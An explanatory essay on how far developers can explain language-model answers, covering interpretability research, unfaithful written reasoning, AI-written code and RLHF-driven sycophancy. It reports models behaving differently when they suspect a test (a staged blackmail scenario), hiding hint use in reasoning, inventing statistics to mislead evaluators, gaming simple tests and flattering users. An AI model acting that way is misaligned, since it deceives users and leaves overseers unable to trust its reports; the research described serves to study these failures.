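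## Whether developers can say why a model gave an answer

Developers of large language models often admit that they don't know why a model gave a particular answer. If they are right, the first step of the reassurance fails, at least for the kind of AI behind chatbots, because the fact that people built a system doesn't mean that anyone understands it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but doesn't decide the plant's exact shape. Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented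 in the history of technology. That seems doubtful, since aspirin was used for decades before researchers understood how it worked. But his description of the models matches what Anthropic's researchers report. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's 2025 summary of their work, states that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

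Developers made similar admissions in 2026. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a structure that emerged inside Claude without anybody designing it, and adds that the researchers don't know what determines which concepts enter it. Microsoft's Nadella made his admission in October.

Companies have little reason to invent an admission like this. Amodei had some reason to stress the problem, since he was arguing for more research on it and hoped Anthropic would gain a commercial advantage from the results. But he also describes how the problem hurts developers. For example, lenders can't use these models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explainable decision.

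### What the training recipe leaves out

It may seem odd that developers can know the data, the code and the goal of training and still not know the reason for one output. The goal itself is simple. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make this error as small as possible:

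error = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the training text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum, while 0.9 adds only 0.11. Later stages adjust the model further, partly using human feedback.

The training formula rewards the correct token regardless of how the model arrived at it. For example, if the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", a model could predict the 95 because it has memorised that sum, because it adds the units and carries the one, or because it uses some method not taught in schools. If all three methods give 95 the same probability, they get the same error. Reading the training code shows what the procedure rewarded, but not which method the model learned. The training data doesn't show this either, because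 the same text is compatible with all three.

Developers can also record every calculation a model performs to produce an answer. The record would be complete and accurate, but hardly any of the numbers in it would correspond to something a person could name, so it is difficult to work out from the record why the model gave that answer.

### Finding features, tracing them and changing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain why a model gave an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

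The researchers first had to find parts of the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. A neuron, one of the many small sums inside the network, usually responds to several unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The team therefore trained a second model to reproduce the activity of Haiku's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If these texts are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

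Next, the researchers trace how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The team drew a graph of the active features and their influence on one another, removed those that contributed little, and grouped the rest by meaning. The graph showed the Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that bypassed this chain. A feature attribution could have scored the words "Dallas" and "capital", but it would have missed the intermediate step because the word "Texas" is not in the prompt.

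The graph describes the second model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence than a plausible explanation of the graph alone, because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted the wrong changes.

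The same approach can explain answers that matter more. In one test, a prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Haiku suggested asking her about disturbed vision. The researchers traced this suggestion to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When they suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disease of the bile ducts or gall bladder, the other diagnosis it had represented.

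In another test, the prompt described a man with signs of heart failure, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The question was excellent, but the team could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had chosen it by comparing possible diagnoses. A doctor who saw only the answers from the two tests could not have known that the researchers could explain the first far better than the second.

### How the model added 36 and 59

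Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers then asked Haiku to describe its method. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced Haiku again on this longer prompt and found the same two paths as before.

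The reply would satisfy most readers because it describes a valid method that gives the correct sum. It justifies the answer but doesn't explain how Haiku got it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Haiku learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding emerged separately as training adjusted its parameters. People contributed to the explanation by writing the textbooks and answers that Haiku imitates, which made it sound right but didn't make it an accurate description of how Haiku adds.

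Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in different kinds of text, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of journal citations. In the citations, the model had to predict the year in which a journal published volume 36, and the answer was 1995. When the team swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as their account implied.

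Other models may add differently. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, contains a general-purpose addition module that works with circular representations of numbers. Neither developer chose the method its model uses to add.

The example is limited because Haiku gave its answer in a single word and described its method afterwards. If it had first written out the units, the carried 1 and the tens, it might have used those steps to get the answer.

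### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues, specialists with full access to a small model, report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate based on their own judgement, and they stress that even in those cases they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the gaps come from the method. The second model reproduces the first imperfectly, and the researchers cannot interpret the difference. They also leave out what determines which earlier words the model uses, a large part of how a language model works. They simplified the graphs by hand to make them readable, and they published examples in which the method worked.

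Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet. He adds that researchers had traced only a small number of the connections between features, largely by hand, and that larger models are more complicated.

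Amodei was nevertheless optimistic. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei bet that within five to ten years the field would have something like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced models. Such a tool would be valuable, but finding faults in a model is a different task from explaining to a customer why it gave a particular answer.

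### What a model can put into words

When researchers can't explain an answer, they might ask the model to explain it. A July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, helps show when this might work. They looked for internal activity that a model could talk about, whether or not it does.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token. Call this list h, and call the list at the last layer h_final. The team first calculated

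J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative measures how much each number in the final list would shift after a small change to each number in h. The average covers the same token and all later ones, over a thousand different texts. To read a particular h, they then calculated

scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the list, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words this activity would tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts reduces the influence of whatever the model was doing with the concept in any one text.

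The words on the list often appear nowhere in the prompt or the answer. For example, when Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the pattern for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the calculation was using the spider pattern.

But these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In another test, the team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

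| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

After the swap, Claude identified the passage as French but still continued it in Spanish. Its report about the language and its writing came from different parts of its processing. The researchers caused this mismatch, but it shows how a model could give a confident and wrong account of what it is doing.

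The team also removed the most active of these patterns. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a text about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model. A model's own account is therefore more likely to be right when the task requires several steps of reasoning, because the model can then report the intermediate results. Most of the processing for practised tasks, such as choosing the next word in a sentence, happens outside these patterns.

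Anthropic also used the method in safety checks. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to be shut down and had compromising information about the executive responsible, but it never resorted to blackmail. Before the model had written anything, the method picked up the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to suspecting a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. It had apparently held back partly because it detected the test, though someone who saw only the original result would have attributed it to good conduct.

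### How far outsiders accept these findings

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. Neel Nanda is the best placed of them to judge the method. He leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, a competitor. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he reports that his team replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the method gives some access to it.

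Nanda is less sure of the finer details and of how much the method will help in practice. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, so he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. He wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar" of reliably flagging everything important. One reason the method misses things is that it can only find concepts that match a single token. For instance, it could miss an intermediate result of twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that the method gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

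In another of the commentaries, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition case with human behaviour. Experiments on "choice blindness" have shown that people also invent accounts of their own mental processes. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a machine to have perfect self-knowledge, but it doesn't support the reassurance, which requires the reasons given to be correct.

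### Whether written reasoning can be taken at face value

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at a length of several pages. This text is the closest thing to an explanation that most users see. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it is one only if it mentions what actually affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the classic test, from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) concludes that such reasoning is sometimes a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway. However, the 2023 test used older models that developers had not trained specifically to reason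 at length.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, repeated the idea with models that had received such training. As Young describes it, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added one of six kinds of hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion, while others involved information that the model should not have had. The score counts only the answers that the hint changed:

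faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so users can't assume that longer reasoning is more complete. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the study's result as 1 to 20 per cent, possibly because it reports figures for particular kinds of hint rather than averages.

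Chen and colleagues also tested whether more training would help. Young reports that rewarding models for correct outcomes improved the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

In his own study, Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Among these, the share whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

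These numbers are less exact than they look, because they depend on a judgement about what counts as mentioning a hint. In related work that he cites, Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Even if the reasoning mentioned the hint for 90 per cent of the answers that the hint changed, it would leave out a known cause for the other 10 per cent.

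In a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. If they replace the text with meaningless filler and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the text. They can also insert an error and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which errors no longer changed the answer once the model was 70 to 85 per cent of the way through its reasoning, even though a reader would look for the conclusion in the last part.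 In a mathematics example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, tracing showed that Claude first settled on the number the calculation should reach and then produced steps that led to it, which a teacher might have checked one by one without finding an error.

Written reasoning can still be useful. Models can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, and Anthropic notes that writing out intermediate steps lets Claude get around this limit. For a long problem, the text may therefore be part of the calculation. The hint experiments test a less favourable case, in which the model can use the hint without writing anything down. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be very informative for people monitoring a model even if it is an imperfect record. Monitoring is useful if the text reveals bad behaviour often enough, but an applicant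 who wants to know why a model rejected her needs the text to be right in her case.

Even that weaker use is uncertain. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less reliable for monitoring.

Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that makes written reasoning faithful by design. The model translates a question into a short computer program, and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. Anyone who can read the program can see how the answer follows from it, much as with the bank employee's typed rule. The method doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did, and it works only for questions that a program can express, which excludes questions like "Is this applicant's business plan realistic?"

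### How much of the development is still human

The reassurance also depends on humans doing the development, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The percentage is the share of lines of code merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers this a low estimate because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code as well as code typed by people. But lines of code are a crude measure of who developed something. A person may spend a week deciding what to build and then have Claude write 10,000 lines in an afternoon.

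In September, Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. This figure comes closer to measuring who does the development, but it relies on Anthropic's own models to judge who was leading. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it had an interest in impressive numbers since, according to Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* article on the June report, it was preparing to go public.

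People at Anthropic still choose the goals and judge the results. In one project, Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Engineers also direct and review the code that Claude writes. Someone who finds this human involvement reassuring could argue that these decisions are the ones that matter, and that a department head is still responsible for a product without having written every line of code.

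That is a good argument about responsibility but a weaker one about understanding. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human review had become a bottleneck. Claude now also checks proposed changes for faults before they are merged. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

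AI-written code weakens the kind of explanation that human participation supports best, an account of how people made the system and why. Suppose Claude wrote the program that filtered a new model's training data, and an engineer approved it after a quick look. If someone later wants to know why the program dropped certain documents, they can read the code to find the condition responsible. But they may have only Claude to ask why the condition is there, and its reply could be as plausible and as wrong as its account of adding 36 and 59. AI-written code doesn't make the trained model itself harder to read, because people never wrote the numbers inside it.

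## Whether human feedback makes answers more correct or more convincing

Human feedback training gives people their most direct influence on what a chatbot writes. The raters can't explain how the model calculates its answers, but the claim that human involvement makes AI explainable and trustworthy would still be partly right if their ratings made those answers more reliable. Whether they do depends on how well raters can tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct.

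### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard example of the method is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next token. Such a model often doesn't do what it is told. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. They changed its behaviour in three steps:

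1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely.

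The reward model gives every answer a number, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the reward model's probability that a contractor prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

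In the third step, the researchers also penalised the language model for moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors. Otherwise it could drift towards odd text that the reward model happened to overrate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Developers choose β, which sets how strongly the scores influence the model. Suppose A and B were equally likely before training and A scores 1 point more. With β = 1, the model will produce A 73 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 3, it will produce A 95 per cent of the time. Training can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of raters prefer.

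Nobody rates the answers in the third step. People influence that step only through the reward model, which has to estimate how they would have rated answers they never saw.

### What raters can and cannot see

InstructGPT's raters saw the prompt, the competing answers and OpenAI's instructions. They couldn't see how the model had calculated an answer and, according to Ouyang and colleagues, they didn't know the context in which a customer had written the prompt. OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked.

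About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test did this work. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, but to save money OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a chat room, so the ratings also reflect OpenAI's preferences.

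A ranking doesn't record the rater's reasons, so the reward model has to infer them from thousands of examples, and it can get them wrong. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible.

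### Evidence that ratings improve answers

In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of those who had.

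Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness as well as preference, which alone doesn't show that answers became more correct. Some tasks, such as summarising a text, require the model to use only information in the prompt. GPT-3 made something up 41 per cent of the time on these tasks, and InstructGPT 21 per cent. The raters could check these answers fairly well because they had the source text in front of them.

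The gains were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues state in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

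It is still hard to say in general what human feedback adds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls this the biggest question about it and finds that the most compelling answer concerns style. In its example, a large model without this training continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with what looks like a list of the year's news events, while a trained one answers the question. A direct answer is more useful, but a style people like can also make a wrong answer more attractive.

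### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants, even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer in advance, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

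These models are old, so the results don't show how often a current assistant gives in. The study's findings about the ratings are more lasting. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had used in training and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They then fitted the same kind of formula as the lending model to predict which answer the rater preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters therefore rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

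In another experiment, the team wrote or collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each. One agreed persuasively with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained the error. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so they had to judge by what they knew and how the replies read. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction did not include an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher 95 per cent of the time across the whole set.

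When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one this reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some kinds increased during the stage of Claude 2's training that used the reward model. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy more directly by testing 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models learned to act as assistants, and present in every version afterwards. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held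 ones. This links the behaviour to later training, but that includes imitating written answers as well as training on preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause.

There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers have defined sycophancy in practice, and object that none of this research checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A model that reconsiders after a user objects may be behaving reasonably, since the user sometimes knows better, but this is less plausible when the model gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

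### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues explain how training can make sycophancy more common than raters' own preferences would suggest. Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees with such beliefs 20 per cent of the time and corrects them otherwise. Raters are almost evenly split, with 55 per cent preferring the answer that agrees. By the preference formula, that answer scores about 0.20 points more. The formula for the trained model then gives:

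| Strength of training (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the false belief | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 93% |

A slight majority among raters can thus produce a model that agrees nearly every time. The formula describes an ideal case, which real training only approximates. But Shapira and colleagues also report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

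The effect is much weaker when the model is sure of its answer. A model that agreed with the false belief only once in 1,000 times before training would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 10. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to grow where the model was uncertain, which is where a user most needs a correction.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, the penalty would be 0.20, and the model would still agree 20 per cent of the time, as it did before training. Developers would need to apply the penalty carefully, because many users are right and a good answer agrees with them.

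### A study in which evaluators got worse

Agreement is only one way to win over a rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human feedback training makes wrong answers harder to spot in general. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right.
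- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run tests of their own.

The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of that task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. It saw that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest.

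After the model was trained, evaluators approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly any more correct. The table shows how the evaluators' judgement changed.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
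| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This wasn't for lack of effort, since they used their full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

After training, the model argued for its wrong answers more convincingly. It invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, whereas the earlier version sometimes invented nonsense. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an answer. Its faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only about 27 per cent of the full set.

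For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct answers. Its answers were more often correct, and it misled evaluators far less. On the reading task, its arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". This suggests that the misleading answers came from flaws in the reward rather than from training itself.

### The dispute over the study

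In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward models were not given the passage. The model could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. The trained models in the re-run chose the same option, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

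Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With a reward model for general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. This is some of the best recent evidence for human feedback training, because accuracy rose on the same task that had seemed to show the training failing.

The evidence from Chandna and colleagues is limited because they repaired only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would easily spot the repaired model's remaining mistakes. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. The programming experiment also holds up better. Its code cut off about a third of the problems,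 but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters can't check long articles in a limited time either. The evaluators' own task partly supports this, since finishing a 5,000-token passage in three minutes would require reading more than 1,000 words a minute.

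The reply makes the study more useful as an example of bad rating conditions, but it weakens the study's original claim to have tested standard practice. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study measures how strong the effect is when developers do this training properly.

### The update that users liked

One example from outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

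OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

People also checked the model before release. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

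The testers and the users were both "humans in the loop", but they had different jobs. A user who gives a thumbs-up reports that an answer was pleasant or seemed useful at the time, whereas the testers compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted. Paid raters have one advantage over users, because they usually have no stake in the belief the user has expressed. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating user feedback and paid ratings as the same thing.

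OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings are good. *RLHS (2025)* proposes that people rate an answer based on its simulated consequences instead of their first impression. That could help with advice that feels good but turns out badly, provided the simulation is realistic.

### Rating each step

Another remedy is to have people judge smaller pieces of work, because a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. For instance, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Training on final answers alone would reward this solution as much as a proper one, while a rater who marked every step would reject it.

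Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step is correct. It scored a solution by multiplying these chances:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of four steps has a 0.95 chance of being correct, the solution's score is the product of those chances, 0.81. If one step's chance drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.26, and the reader can see which step lowered it. A reward model trained only on final answers would produce one low number for the whole solution.

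The researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used reward models to pick the best one. The reward model trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of problems, compared with 72 per cent for the one trained on final answers. The researchers expected step-level training to produce more readable reasoning, because it rewards a method that people have approved. They didn't test this, because they used the reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Readable steps may still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

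Step ratings work well in school mathematics, where a competent person can check a line in seconds. But they are expensive, and it is unclear what would count as a step in a text such as a letter of advice.

### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A strong model wrote solutions, and a much weaker model learned to judge whether they were correct. The strong model earned its reward in one role for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model, and in another for wrong solutions that convinced it. The deceptive solutions gave the weaker model practice at spotting tricks.

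As training went on, human judges with little time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions but less accurate at checking the deceptive ones. The same method can therefore make a model better at deceiving people if it is rewarded for deception. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to follow. The model trained to write easily checked solutions was somewhat less accurate.

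That last result complicates the comparison in the Wen study, where training on correctness improved evaluators' judgements in programming. Rewarding correct answers removes the incentive to mislead, but it does not reward good explanations. A developer who wants correct answers and good explanations has to reward both, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

### What developers use now

Human ratings are now one of several training signals. OpenAI writes in its account of the GPT-4o update that a model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models, and is then trained with rewards for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's guidelines and liked by users. Models also supply some of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic was already using human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness to train Claude 2's reward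 model.

When a program can check an answer, developers can do without a rater's opinion. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model largely on whether its final answers in mathematics and code were correct. The company kept reward models based on preferences for more open questions. It also tried rewarding individual steps but abandoned this, partly because it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was right.

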